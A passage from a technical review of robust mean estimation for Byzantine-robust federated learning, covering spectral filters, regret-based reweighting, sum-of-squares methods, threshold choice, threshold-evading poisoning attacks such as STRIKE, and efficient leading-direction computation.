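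The leading direction is now e, which contains no information about the shift. A filter that computed the leading direction only once would remove the decoys and return an average that is still off by 2.7. If the filter recomputes it, it finds u in the second round and removes the rest of the corrupted vectors. An attacker with more corrupted vectors can set up more decoys, so the number of rounds depends on the attack. Each round needs a new leading direction, and computing these directions accounts for most of the filter's computation when d is large.

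### Where these algorithms came from

The efficient estimators known before 2016 had errors that grew like a power of d. Two groups independently found better ones that year. Lai and colleagues dealt with decoys by keeping half of the directions instead of one. Their algorithm first limits the influence of very distant vectors, which caps the total variance. The half of the directions with the least variance must then have little excess variance, so the plain average is reliable there. The algorithm keeps that part of the average and repeats the procedure within the other half until one dimension is left, where it takes the median. With 10,000 coordinates, this takes about 14 halvings. The errors from different halvings are perpendicular, so the total error grows only like the square root of the number of halvings, or √(log d). Lai and colleagues reported that their code handled 5,000 vectors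 of 500 coordinates in a couple of seconds on a laptop.

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* removed the dependence on d altogether for Gaussians and several other families of distributions. It contains the first filter of this kind and a second algorithm based on convex programming. The second algorithm searches for weights, none larger than 1/((1 − ε)n), that make the variance small in every direction. If a candidate set of weights leaves too much variance along some direction, that direction gives a linear inequality that the candidate violates and the ideal weights satisfy, so the search can discard every set of weights that violates it. This algorithm runs in polynomial time but relies on the ellipsoid method, which is slow in practice. Finding outliers by projecting onto the leading direction is an older idea. Diakonikolas and Kane trace it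 to work on training linear classifiers with malicious data, where a hard cut-off led to errors that grew with log d.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, found that a naive implementation of the first filter removed no outliers in many realistic cases, because many of its steps were too conservative. They tuned the removal cut-off on data, which let the filter handle a much larger fraction of corruption. They also proved a bias of order √ε · √‖Σ‖ for any distribution with bounded variance, given about (d/ε) · log d vectors. For this result they chose the cut-off at random, with higher values more likely. In tests on synthetic data with up to hundreds of dimensions, the error was almost indistinguishable from sampling noise, while the errors of earlier methods grew with the dimension. They also tested their algorithm on genetic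 data whose two main directions of variation roughly reproduce a map of Europe. A few corrupted samples ruined the map, and the algorithm recovered it.

### No-regret reweighting

Two other families of polynomial-time aggregators reach bounds that do not grow with d. Choudhary and colleagues present both as variants of the filter's loop that handle outliers differently. No-regret reweighting is the more similar of the two to the filter. Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020) developed it in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization* by treating the filter as a repeated game.

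In each round of such a game, a player spreads weight over n options and then learns how much each option cost. The player's regret is the extra cost compared with the best fixed set of weights in hindsight. Here the options are the submitted vectors, and the cost of a vector is its score τᵢ along the current leading direction. The player updates the weights with a standard rule called multiplicative weights:

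wᵢ ← wᵢ · (1 − τᵢ / (2ρ))

where ρ is at least as large as any score that can occur. The weights always sum to 1, and after each update the algorithm adjusts them so that none exceeds 1/((1 − ε)n). This cap prevents the weight from piling up on a few vectors. After a set number of rounds, the algorithm returns the average from the round with the smallest leading variance.

A standard theorem limits the player's regret against every fixed set of weights, including weights the server has no way to compute. Hopkins and colleagues apply it to the weights that are equal on the honest vectors and zero on the corrupted ones. The loss of those weights in any round is at most ‖Σ‖ plus the squared distance from the honest average to the current one. As in the analysis of the filter, that squared distance is at most a fraction of the current variance. The player's own loss is roughly the leading variance,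 so the theorem limits the average leading variance over the rounds. The proof bounds this average by 60 · ‖Σ‖, so the leading variance is at most 60 · ‖Σ‖ in at least one round.

For ε up to 0.1, the bias is of order √ε · √‖Σ‖, and a variant tolerates any corrupted fraction below one half. The constants are loose. Setting ε = 0.1 in the last step of the proof gives a bound of 12.5 · √‖Σ‖, which is worse than the plain average's error of 10 under the attack in the running example. But the bound holds against every attack and, unlike that error, does not grow with d.

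The updates also remove less weight per round than the filter's. If ρ is 20,000, roughly the squared distance between two honest vectors, the corrupted vectors in the running example lose only a fifth of their weight in the first round. The analysis needs a number of rounds proportional to d. Each round needs only an approximate leading direction that captures at least seven eighths of the largest variance, so a round takes time of order nd and the whole run takes about nd². Choudhary and colleagues list a longer running time, (n + d³) · d, in a comparison that allows d³ operations for finding an exact leading direction. Hopkins and colleagues also adapt a faster scheme that penalises many directions at once and takes about nd in total, apart from logarithmic factors. For a million vectors of 10,000 coordinates, this reduces the number of operations from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁰, ignoring constants.

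### Sum-of-squares programs

Kothari and Steurer's *Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares* (2017) replaces the search for bad vectors with a search for a plausible version of the honest data. The method looks for n vectors that match the submitted ones in all but a fraction ε of places, and whose moments satisfy the limits assumed for the honest data. Moments are averages of powers, such as the average fourth power of the projections onto a direction. The original honest vectors meet both conditions, so a solution exists. Any other solution differs from them in at most a fraction 2ε of places and satisfies the same moment limits, which restrict its tails, so its average must be close to theirs.

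Finding a solution directly is intractable. Even checking a limit on fourth moments in every direction is NP-hard in general. Kothari and Steurer therefore require the limit to have a short proof that uses sums of squares. A polynomial that is a sum of squares can never be negative. For instance, 2x² − 2xy + y² equals x² + (x − y)². A computer can search for such decompositions with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. The aggregator uses semidefinite programming to solve a relaxed version of the whole problem. The solution behaves in many respects like a probability distribution over plausible datasets, and the aggregator outputs the average under that distribution.

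The stronger assumption gives a better bound. If moments up to an even order k obey suitable limits with short proofs, the bias is at most a constant times √k · ε^(1 − 1/k) · √‖Σ‖. With k = 4 and ε = 0.01, the factor ε^(3/4) is 0.03, compared with 0.1 for √ε. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, a filter can achieve the same dependence on ε when the honest variance is known to be 1 in every direction. Sum-of-squares also works when the covariance is unknown, and if ε is small enough, it limits the bias in each direction in proportion to the standard deviation in that direction. For the tilted cigar, the limit along the short axis would be a third of the limit along the long one, whereas the filter's bound allows the larger bias in both. Suitable distributions include those with independent coordinates whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, linear transformations of these, and mixtures.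 Neural-network gradients need not belong to any of these classes.

The main drawback is size. The required number of vectors grows like d raised to a power proportional to k, and d² alone is 100 million in the running example. The optimisation problem has a variable for every coordinate of every vector, plus more variables for the proof. In 2018, Diakonikolas and colleagues wrote that the semidefinite programs proposed for a related problem, robust principal component analysis, were infeasible for matrices with more than about a hundred rows. *SoS Degree Reduction with Applications to Clustering and Robust Moment Estimation* (2021) describes a line of work that avoids the large program by extracting a faster algorithm, based on leading directions, from the sum-of-squares proof. Researchers usually have to tailor such an algorithm to each problem.

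## Setting the threshold and the assumed corrupted fraction

Someone has to choose a filter's threshold ξ before it runs, and a safe choice depends on the variance of the honest vectors and on the corrupted fraction ε. Both were known in the running example, but neither is known on a real server. If ξ is below the honest variance, the filter keeps discarding honest vectors even when there is no attack. If ξ is far above it, an attacker can move the average a long way before the filter starts removing vectors.

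### The largest shift that triggers no removal

The exact variance formula from the previous section also gives the attacker's best move. An attacker who knows ξ wants the largest shift b that keeps the variance along v at ξ. Spreading the corrupted vectors out along v would use up variance without moving the average, so the attacker puts them all at the same position along v, which makes the corrupted variance zero. With σ² for the honest variance along v, the condition is

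(1 − ε) · σ² + (1 − ε) · b²/ε = ξ

and solving for b gives

b = √( ε · (ξ − (1 − ε)σ²) / (1 − ε) )

In the running example, σ² is 1 and ε is 0.1. A threshold of √20, or about 4.47, allows a shift of 0.63, and a threshold of 9 allows 0.95. For b = 0.63, the corrupted vectors lie 6.3 along v, farther out than almost any honest vector, but the filter removes nothing until the variance exceeds ξ.

Choudhary and colleagues derive a closely related formula, √ε · √((ξ − σ²)/(ε + (1 − ε)²)), which gives 0.62 here. Their formula differs slightly because they measure bias from the average of all the original vectors and solve a slightly stricter condition. They also prove that placing corrupted vectors opposite the honest average does not raise the variance in any other direction above the threshold. The attack therefore achieves a bias of order √ε · √ξ, the same order as the upper bound on the filter's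 bias, so a better proof could improve the filter's guarantee only by a constant factor. HIDRA, their attack on block-wise filters, repeats this shift in every block.

The formula also shows that directions with little honest variance are the most exposed. For the tilted cigar, ‖Σ‖ is 9, so a threshold of √20 · ‖Σ‖ is about 40. This threshold allows a shift of 1.9 along the cigar, which is 0.63 standard deviations. Across the cigar, where the standard deviation is 1, it allows a shift of 2.1, or 2.1 standard deviations.

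### Which multiple of the honest variance

Choudhary and colleagues report multiples of ‖Σ‖ between √20 and 9 in earlier work. They take the 9 from Diakonikolas and colleagues' practical filter and the √20 from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*. The theory in that second paper uses a longer expression, which for n submitted vectors reads

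ξ = 2(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)² · (1 + d · log(d/δ)/(εn)) · ‖Σ‖

Here δ is the acceptable probability of failure, and ‖Σ‖ belongs to the distribution that the honest vectors come from, not to the sample. The factor in the middle approaches 1 when n is much larger than d. The first factor is the multiple from the previous section, 2.8 at ε = 0.1. It grows quickly with ε, and the attacker's room grows with it:

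| Assumed ε | Required multiple of ‖Σ‖ | Largest undetected shift, if ε is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.3 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 8.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 4.4 |

By this formula, a multiple of √20 is enough for corrupted fractions up to about 0.2, and a multiple of 9 is enough up to about 0.3.

Underestimating ε is worse than overestimating it. If the true fraction is 0.1 and the server assumes 0.3, its threshold of 8.8 allows a shift of 0.93 instead of 0.46, which is larger but still bounded. If the true fraction is 0.3 and the server assumes 0.1, the filter removes vectors when the variance is between 2.8 and 8.8, even though the honest vectors may hold more than half of the total score. An attacker can then make the filter remove more weight from honest vectors than from corrupted ones, and the proof no longer applies to the result.

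Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, fixed the assumed fraction and varied the true one. The best algorithms were not very sensitive to the difference as long as the assumed fraction was at least as large as the true one. Anderson and Phillips's own thresholds contain no ε, which probably helps. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean is more sensitive because the assumed fraction sets how many values it discards. On clean data, its error rose markedly as the assumed fraction increased. They also cite a method by Jain and colleagues (2022) that wraps around a robust estimator and achieves the optimal order of error without knowing ε. RandEigen needs no preset threshold but still takes ε as an input.

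### Estimating the honest variance

To use the multiple, the server needs a value for ‖Σ‖. Choudhary and colleagues suggest estimating it from a small set of clean vectors, and they assume that the attacker also knows the estimate. In their experiments, they follow the set-up of Zhu and colleagues and fix the estimate at 10⁻⁵ for every block of 1,000 coordinates.

Lee and colleagues object that a trainer may have no clean data. Even a trainer who has some would first need to run the training on it to learn the variance of the honest gradients at each step. If a cautious trainer instead sets the threshold high, an attacker can place vectors just below it.

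A server without clean data can try to estimate the variance from the vectors it receives. Anderson and Phillips did this by rescaling the data so that the average variance per coordinate was 1. Corrupted vectors inflate this estimate, which makes the threshold too high. They still preferred it to a more robust estimate from Lai and colleagues, which was often far too low when the corruption was hard to detect. They consider underestimates potentially more harmful, because the variance of the honest vectors alone may then exceed the threshold, so the filter never meets its stopping condition.

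The rescaling failed on real data. Anderson and Phillips collected 400 sentences that use the word "field" for open land and 400 that use it for a branch of study. They used four language models to turn each occurrence into a vector of 384 to 768 coordinates, and tried to estimate the average "land" vector from a set contaminated with "study" vectors. The filter performed far worse than plain averaging, even when they added no contamination.

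A low effective rank may explain this. Rescaling the average variance to 1 also makes the leading variance 1 only if the honest vectors vary equally in all directions. Vectors with 768 coordinates and an effective rank of 20 would have a leading variance of 38 after rescaling. The threshold that Anderson and Phillips use would be about 8 for 400 such vectors, so the filter would keep removing honest ones.

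They also tested quantum entropy scoring, a filter that scores each vector along many high-variance directions at once. It came close to the average of the honest vectors, but only with a rule that stopped it once it had removed more than twice the assumed corrupted fraction. Without that rule, it did significantly worse than the plain average. The same rule barely helped the ordinary filter. Limiting removals is easy to add, but it cannot correct the result when a filter has already picked the wrong vectors.

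### Fewer vectors than coordinates

So far the running example has assumed far more vectors than coordinates. A federated server may receive 100 vectors of 10,000 coordinates, or of many more. One hundred vectors vary around their average in at most 99 directions. The total variance is still about 10,000, so it averages about 101 in each of those directions, and the leading one must have at least that much. Random-matrix theory puts the leading variance of such Gaussian data near

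(1 + √(d/n))² = (1 + 10)² = 121

although the distribution has a variance of 1 in every direction. Anderson and Phillips prove an upper bound of similar form. For these numbers it keeps the leading variance below 152 with a probability of at least 96 per cent.

A filter needs a threshold above 121 to leave the honest vectors alone, and √20 times that value is 541. The honest variance along a direction chosen without looking at the data is still about 1, so with a threshold of 541 the largest undetected shift is √(0.1 · (541 − 0.9)/0.9), or about 7.7. The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes and adds the sampling error, √(d/n).

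| Vectors (n) | Honest spectral norm | Largest undetected shift, ξ = √20 · ‖Σ‖ | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 121 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1.7 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 0.71 | 0.1 |

With 100 vectors and a multiple of 9, the threshold would be 1,089. The original attack in the running example, which put the corrupted vectors at distance 100, raises the variance along v only to about 901, so the filter would remove nothing and return the plain average, with its bias of 10.

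Ignoring this effect is worse than allowing for it. Anderson and Phillips tested the ordinary filter and entropy scoring with the threshold 1 + 3ε · log(1/ε), which suits Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction and very many samples. They took it from Diakonikolas and colleagues' code for the ordinary filter, and reused it for entropy scoring because the paper introducing that method gave no constants for its threshold. At ε = 0.1 the threshold is 1.69. With 500 vectors of 500 coordinates, the honest spectral norm is about 4, so even clean data exceed the threshold, and both filters kept removing vectors until very few remained.

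| Aggregator, ε = 0.1 | Error, 500 vectors | Error, 200 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Filter, uncorrected threshold | 13.5 | 17.1 |
| Filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Entropy scoring, uncorrected threshold | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| Entropy scoring, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |

A single such vector lies about 22 from the true mean, so an error near 21 means that the filter removed almost all of the vectors. The corrected threshold is (1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)², with t = 10 as a safety margin. It brought the error of both filters close to that of the honest vectors alone, about 1.05 and 1.67. These results show that the correction stops needless removal, but they don't measure how much an adaptive attacker could gain, because Anderson and Phillips took their attacks from the literature and did not design them to stay just below the new threshold.

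The general theory gives a far higher threshold. For 100 vectors, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the middle factor in the formula from Zhu and colleagues is about 11,500, which gives a threshold of about 32,000 and would allow a shift of 60. Their formula has to cover every distribution with bounded variance, including those with rare and very distant honest vectors, while the threshold of 121 holds only for Gaussian data. Gradients may fall anywhere between these two cases.

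Sample size also matters when a server estimates ‖Σ‖ from clean data. Suppose it has 1,000 clean vectors but aggregates 100 at a time. The covariance of the clean set has a spectral norm of about 17, so the server sets its threshold at √20 · 17, or about 77. For each batch of 100 honest vectors, the norm is about 121, which exceeds the threshold, so the filter discards honest vectors in every round. The server should estimate ‖Σ‖ from clean batches of the same size as the ones it filters.

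### What a guarantee for the sample promises

The filter's guarantee still holds with few vectors, but with only 100 of them √‖Σ‖ is 11 instead of 1. The bound of 0.93 · √‖Σ‖, derived in the previous section for a threshold of 3 · ‖Σ‖, then allows a bias of about 10. This is as large as the plain average's bias in the running example, although the filter's bound holds against every attack.

The bound also measures distance from the average of the honest vectors received, not from the mean of their distribution. No aggregator can guarantee an estimate much closer to that mean than the sampling error. The lower bound in Zhu and colleagues is of order √(ε + d/n) · √‖Σ‖, where Σ is again the distribution's covariance, and the d/n term remains even without an attack. Here d/n is 100 and ε is 0.1, so sampling error dominates.

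A shift of 7.7 can matter more than a sampling error of 10 over many training steps, because the attacker can push in the same direction every time, while sampling errors point in a new random direction at each step. After 100 steps with fresh data, the sampling errors add up to a distance of about 10 · √100 = 100, and the attacker's shifts can add up to 770.

### Honest clients whose data differ

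Clients in federated learning rarely hold the same kind of data. For example, some phone owners write in two languages and others in only one, so gradients from honest clients differ. Averaging more examples per client reduces the random variation within each client's gradient but not the differences between clients.

Say 5 per cent of the honest clients in the running example hold unusual data, so their gradients lie 20 away from the others along some direction u. This adds 0.05 · 0.95 · 20² = 19 to the honest variance along u, for a total of 20. If the server's threshold is √20 ≈ 4.5, based on the assumption that ‖Σ‖ = 1, the server will remove almost all of these clients. Removing them moves the average by 0.05 · 20 = 1 even without an attack, and their data then has almost no effect on the model. Using the correct value, ‖Σ‖ = 20, raises the threshold to 89 and keeps these clients, but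 corrupted clients can then shift the average by up to 3.1 in any other direction without being detected, instead of 0.63.

More careful tuning cannot remove this conflict entirely. The lower bound for bounded variance holds because the server cannot distinguish an honest distant minority of size εn from a corrupted one. The same ambiguity arises when honest clients differ from one another, so an error of √ε · σ/2 is unavoidable, where σ is the spread between clients, however many examples each client holds.

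Anderson and Phillips observed something similar with synthetic data. They drew the honest vectors from three equally large groups with different means and placed the corrupted vectors in a fourth cluster. Several methods that had worked well on a single Gaussian, including the filter, performed worse as the corrupted fraction grew. They suggest that these methods probably sometimes discarded an entire honest group.

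Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, designed an attack that uses this weakness. They divided a dataset of small colour photographs unevenly among 100 clients, trained a model without any attacker and plotted the honest gradients. Many formed a dense group well away from the average of all the honest gradients.

They argue that robust aggregators generally favor such dense groups, and illustrate this with a definition of robustness from Allouah and colleagues (2023). If f of the n vectors may be corrupted, the definition applies to every group of n − f vectors, because any of them could be the honest one. For each group, the squared distance between the aggregator's output and the group's average must be at most a constant κ times the group's total variance. This bound is smallest for the tightest group, so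 the output has to stay close to that group's average. The definition is also looser than a bound based on the spectral norm. In the running example, the honest total variance is 10,000, so κ = 0.1 allows a bias of up to about 32.

Their attack, STRIKE, first looks for the dense group by selecting the n − 2f honest gradients that lie farthest along the line from the honest average towards the coordinate-wise median. It then places the f corrupted gradients near the centre of this group and pushes them away from the honest average, but never farther from any member than the group's diameter. Together these n − f vectors look like the honest majority, while the f honest clients left outside look like the attackers.

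On the photographs, STRIKE reduced the accuracy of a model trained with Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several selected vectors, to 42.9 per cent, compared with 47.6 per cent under the most damaging of six earlier attacks. On a set of larger images, accuracy was 27.2 per cent under STRIKE and 52.7 per cent under the most damaging earlier attack. STRIKE's effect on DnC, which like a filter removes vectors far out along a leading direction, depended on the data. On the photographs, STRIKE reduced accuracy with DnC to 59.2 per cent, less than two points below the most damaging earlier attack. On a collection of handwritten characters with 20 per cent corrupted clients, Liu and colleagues report that STRIKE improved on the best earlier attack by 57.84 per cent. They did not test a filter with an explicit variance threshold.

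### Using a small trusted dataset

Besides estimating ‖Σ‖, a server with some clean data of its own can use that data to replace the clients' vectors in the directions where they are least reliable, as Liu, Huang and colleagues do in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*. Their algorithm takes a threshold and a small number p of directions. It removes vectors until at most p − 1 directions have a variance above the threshold. It then uses a gradient computed from the clean data in the p directions with the most variance, and the average of the remaining client vectors in all the others.

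The trusted set can be small because it has to cover only a few directions. If each trusted example has variance 1 in every direction, a gradient averaged over 100 of them has a sampling error of √(10,000/100) = 10 across all 10,000 coordinates, but only √(9/100) = 0.3 across nine directions. The theorem requires the number of directions, p, to exceed 8/(1 − ε), where ε is the corrupted fraction, so nine are enough at ε = 0.1. The method also works when most clients are corrupted, which is impossible for an aggregator that uses only the clients' vectors, but at ε = 0.9 it needs more than 80 directions. Earlier methods with trusted data, such as Zeno, have errors that grow with √d. Liu and colleagues remove that factor and prove a lower bound that matches their error up to a constant, provided there are enough clients.

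The number of vectors needed grows roughly in proportion to d, so the shortage of vectors remains a problem. For 100 clients, 10,000 coordinates and ε = 0.1, their theorem for the strong contamination model requires a threshold more than 110,000 times the variance of an honest client's vector. The theory also assumes that the attacker has not seen the trusted data, and that the trusted data come from the same distribution as every honest client's data. If clients' data differ, the server would need a trusted set that represents all of them, including the unusual clients that a filter would remove.

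## Finding the leading direction among millions of coordinates

A filter computes a new leading direction in every round, and gradients have many more coordinates than the 10,000 in the running example. In Choudhary and colleagues' largest experiment, 100 clients trained a small image classifier with about 1.7 million parameters, so n was 100 and d was about 1.7 million. At four bytes per number, the 100 vectors fill about 680 megabytes, and a plain average takes about 170 million additions. A filter needs more computation than that, and how much more depends almost entirely on how it finds the leading direction.

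### Building the covariance matrix

The most direct method is to compute the full covariance matrix and run a standard eigenvector routine on it. The matrix has d² = 2.9 × 10¹² entries and takes up 11.6 terabytes. An exact routine needs on the order of d³ operations, or 4.9 × 10¹⁸. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that it takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for d = 10,000. With 170 times as many coordinates, it would take 170³ times as long, or about 23 years per round.

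They conclude that the computation has to be split up when d is large, so implementations cut the vectors into blocks, typically of 1,000 coordinates, and filter each block separately. But the 23 years come from using the covariance matrix, which the filter doesn't need. The matrix's 2.9 trillion entries are all computed from only 170 million submitted numbers, so almost all of them are redundant.

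### A matrix of inner products

Let A be the n × d matrix whose i-th row is the centred vector xᵢ − m. The covariance matrix of the submitted vectors is C = AᵀA/n. Multiplying in the other order gives a much smaller n × n matrix, G = AAᵀ/n. Its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the i-th and j-th centred vectors, divided by n.

Suppose u is an eigenvector of G of length 1, with eigenvalue λ. Then

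C(Aᵀu) = Aᵀ(AAᵀ/n)u = Aᵀ(Gu) = λ(Aᵀu)

so Aᵀu, which is a weighted sum of the centred vectors, is an eigenvector of C with the same eigenvalue. The argument also works in reverse, so C and G have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and the top eigenvector of G gives the leading direction exactly.

The filter does not even need to write this direction down. Aᵀu has length √(nλ), and projecting the centred vectors onto it gives √(nλ) · u. The score of vector i is therefore

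τᵢ = nλuᵢ²

which the server can read off from G alone.

Computing the inner products takes n²d = 1.7 × 10¹⁰ multiplications, or half that if the server computes each pair only once. The 150-second estimate implies a rate of roughly 7 billion operations per second, so all 1.7 × 10¹⁰ multiplications would take under three seconds. G has 10,000 entries, and finding its eigenvectors takes about n³ = 1 million operations.

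Later rounds are almost free. When the weights change, the average moves to a new point m′, and the server needs inner products of vectors centred there:

(xᵢ − m′)·(xⱼ − m′) = xᵢ·xⱼ − xᵢ·m′ − m′·xⱼ + m′·m′

Since m′ is a weighted average of the submitted vectors, every term on the right is a combination of inner products that the server already has. The server also multiplies row i of A by the square root of vector i's weight, which again changes only the small matrix. It uses the full vectors again only once, at the end, to compute the final average. In practice, it should subtract the plain average from each vector before taking any inner products, and store each inner product in eight bytes. Otherwise, rounding error from a large component common to all the vectors would swamp the differences between them.

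The table can also be computed when the vectors are too large for one machine's memory. An inner product is a sum over coordinates, so ten machines can each compute a 100-by-100 table from a tenth of the coordinates, and the sum of these tables is the full table. The filter still makes one decision about each whole vector, whereas block-wise aggregation makes a separate decision for each block.

For 100 vectors, the block-wise shortcut is also slower than the exact calculation. Finding exact eigenvectors for 1,700 blocks of 1,000 coordinates takes about 1,700 · 1,000³ = 1.7 × 10¹² operations per round, a hundred times as many as computing the inner products once. Choudhary and colleagues ran one of the older attacks for only 20 training steps because the filter removed the corrupted vectors one at a time and recomputed the eigenvectors after each removal.

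The method's running time grows with n², so it is slow when n is large. With 10,000 vectors, the inner products take 1.7 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, or about seven hours at the same rate, and each later round takes another 150 seconds. When n reaches d, G is as large as the covariance matrix. The method is therefore fastest when the server has few vectors, but the filter's guarantee is also weakest then, because of sampling error and an inflated ‖Σ‖.

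### Power iteration

Power iteration also avoids forming the covariance matrix C, and the computation grows only in proportion to n. It starts from a random direction v, replaces v by Cv, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. The server computes Cv by taking the n inner products (xᵢ − m)·v, multiplying each centred vector xᵢ − m by its inner product, and adding the results. One step takes about 2nd = 340 million multiplications and needs 14 megabytes of memory for two extra vectors.

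This finds the leading direction because the starting vector is a sum of components along the eigenvectors of C, and each step multiplies every component by the variance along its eigenvector. The component with the largest variance therefore outgrows the rest. If the two largest variances are 100 and 50, the second component halves relative to the leading one at each step. If they are 100 and 99.99, separating the two components takes tens of thousands of steps.

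A filter does not need to separate two directions with variances 100 and 99.99, because any mixture of them has a variance of at least 99.99 and corrupted vectors stand out along it just as well. The iteration only has to suppress directions whose variance is well below the maximum, say seven eighths of it or less. With 100 vectors, at most 99 directions have any variance, and the first step removes everything else. For a typical random start, the squared length of the remaining unwanted part after k steps is at most about 98 · (7/8)²ᵏ times that of the leading component. This bound falls to 1 per cent after about 35 steps.

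Approximating the leading direction affects only the decision to stop. The earlier proof that corrupted vectors lose more weight than honest ones holds for any direction whose variance exceeds the threshold, not just the leading one. If the filter stops because the direction it found has variance 3 · ‖Σ‖, the true maximum variance could be about 3.4 · ‖Σ‖. At ε = 0.1, this raises the certified shift from 0.58 to 0.62 times √‖Σ‖.

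The server should draw the starting direction after the vectors arrive. If the attacker knows this direction in advance, they can place the corrupted vectors perpendicular to it, and the iteration will take longer to find them.

The table compares the three methods for n = 100 and d = 1.7 million. Working memory comes on top of the vectors themselves.

| Method | Working memory | Multiplications, first round | Multiplications, each later round |
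|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance matrix, exact eigenvectors | 11.6 TB | 4.9 × 10¹⁸ | 4.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Matrix of inner products | under 0.1 MB | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ |
| Power iteration, 35 steps | 14 MB | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ |

With 100 vectors, the matrix of inner products is a better choice than power iteration if the filter needs more than one round. With 10,000 vectors, power iteration is faster, since its roughly 50 steps take about four and a half minutes on one core, while computing the matrix takes seven hours.

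### Algorithms that run in time close to nd

A filter can be slow even when each round is fast, because an attacker can force many rounds by placing decoys along many perpendicular directions. Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge (2018), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*, put the number of rounds at up to order d, which makes the total time order nd². Lee and colleagues give the same total for earlier filters but attribute it to the time needed to compute one leading direction. The distinction matters when n is small, because each round removes at least one vector and the filter never removes more than 2εn in total. With 100 vectors and ε = 0.1, it needs at most 20 rounds, whatever d is.

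Cheng and colleagues avoid the long sequence of rounds by searching for the centre of the honest data instead of the outliers. They start from a guess, the coordinate-wise median, and look for weights on the vectors that make the largest mean squared distance from the guess, over all directions, as small as possible. As in the older method based on convex programming, no vector may have much more than an equal share of the weight. For honest data with variance 1 in every direction, the smallest achievable value is close to 1 + r², where r is the distance from the guess to the true mean. There are two cases:

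- If the value is close to 1, the weighted average is accurate, and the algorithm returns it.
- If the value is larger, the optimisation also yields a proof that no weights could do much better. The proof takes the form of a matrix whose leading direction lies within about 35 degrees of the line from the guess to the true mean. The algorithm moves the guess along this direction, choosing between forwards and backwards by comparing the optimal values at both points. Each move reduces the distance by at least a quarter.

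The coordinate-wise median starts at a distance of order ε√d for this kind of data, so a number of moves proportional to log d is enough.

Up to logarithmic factors, the running time is nd divided by a power of ε. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) gives this factor as 1/ε⁶. At ε = 0.1 the factor is a million, only slightly better than the extra factor of d = 1.7 million in the filter's worst case. At ε = 0.05 it is 64 million, which is worse than the filter's worst case. The theorem for bounded variance also requires on the order of (d/ε) · log d vectors, or about 240 million at ε = 0.1 if the constant is 1.

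Choudhary and colleagues object that the algorithm relies on solving a semidefinite program in linear time, and they know of no solver that can do this for high d. This is too strong as a theoretical objection, because Cheng and colleagues reduce their programs to a type that two 2016 papers show how to solve in nearly linear time. The objection does agree with what Dong and colleagues wrote about software in 2019, when they called such solvers "not yet practical".

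The entropy scoring that Anderson and Phillips tested comes from Dong and colleagues. In place of a single direction, it uses a matrix that spreads weight over all the eigenvectors of C:

U = exp(αC) / trace(exp(αC)), with scores τᵢ = (xᵢ − m)ᵀU(xᵢ − m)

The weight on each eigenvector is proportional to e raised to α times its variance. If α is zero, all directions count equally and the score is the squared distance from the average, divided by d. If α is very large, only the leading direction counts and the score is the same as the ordinary filter's. Values in between cover every direction with unusually high variance. Suppose an attacker in the running example has raised the variance to 50 along ten perpendicular directions and left it at 1 elsewhere. With α = 0.5, each of the ten directions gets almost a tenth of the weight. The ordinary filter may need ten rounds to handle all ten directions,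 while the new score exposes all ten groups of corrupted vectors in the first round.

The matrix U is as large as C, so the algorithm never stores it. Instead, it estimates the scores from a small random sketch of U, and the analysis allows an error of 10 per cent in each score. The proof also uses matrices from earlier rounds, so that the algorithm cannot keep suppressing one set of directions while another stays high. The algorithm takes on the order of (log d)² rounds, and its total running time is nd up to logarithmic factors, with no power of 1/ε.

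The hidden constants are large. In the proof outline, lowering the leading variance by a quarter may take 20 · log d rounds, or about 290 for 1.7 million coordinates. The ordinary filter takes at most 20 rounds in total when n is 100. The algorithm also stops once the leading variance is below about 100 times the assumed limit on the honest variance. At ε = 0.1, the filter's certificate would then allow a shift of 3.3 · √‖Σ‖ instead of 0.58 · √‖Σ‖, so a practical version would need a lower stopping threshold. The theorem covers only "sufficiently small" ε and gives no explicit bound.

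Choudhary and colleagues also object that this algorithm's analysis relies on knowing the number of corrupted directions, but the published theorem does not support this. The algorithm's inputs are the vectors, an upper limit on ε and an acceptable probability of failure, and the detailed pseudocode adds limits on how far the honest vectors' mean and variance may deviate. The confusion may come from the paper's experiments, in which Dong and colleagues varied the number of outlier directions to generate test data.

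Dong and colleagues published code for the scoring part of their method, with a plain version that handled 1,024 coordinates and a faster, approximate version that handled 8,192. In one test, they added artificial dead pixels to about 500 of 5,000 small photographs and ranked all the images by score. The new score placed damaged images above intact ones more reliably than the ordinary leading-direction score. However, they had first used about 5,000 other photographs to rescale the data so that intact images varied about equally in all directions. A server could not rescale gradients this way without a set of clean ones.

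These two papers conflict with Lee and colleagues' claim that RandEigen is the first strong aggregator whose running time is nd up to logarithmic factors. Their table of earlier aggregators includes neither paper. RandEigen, which works in a random projection, may still be the more practical algorithm.

### Whether the bottleneck is fundamental

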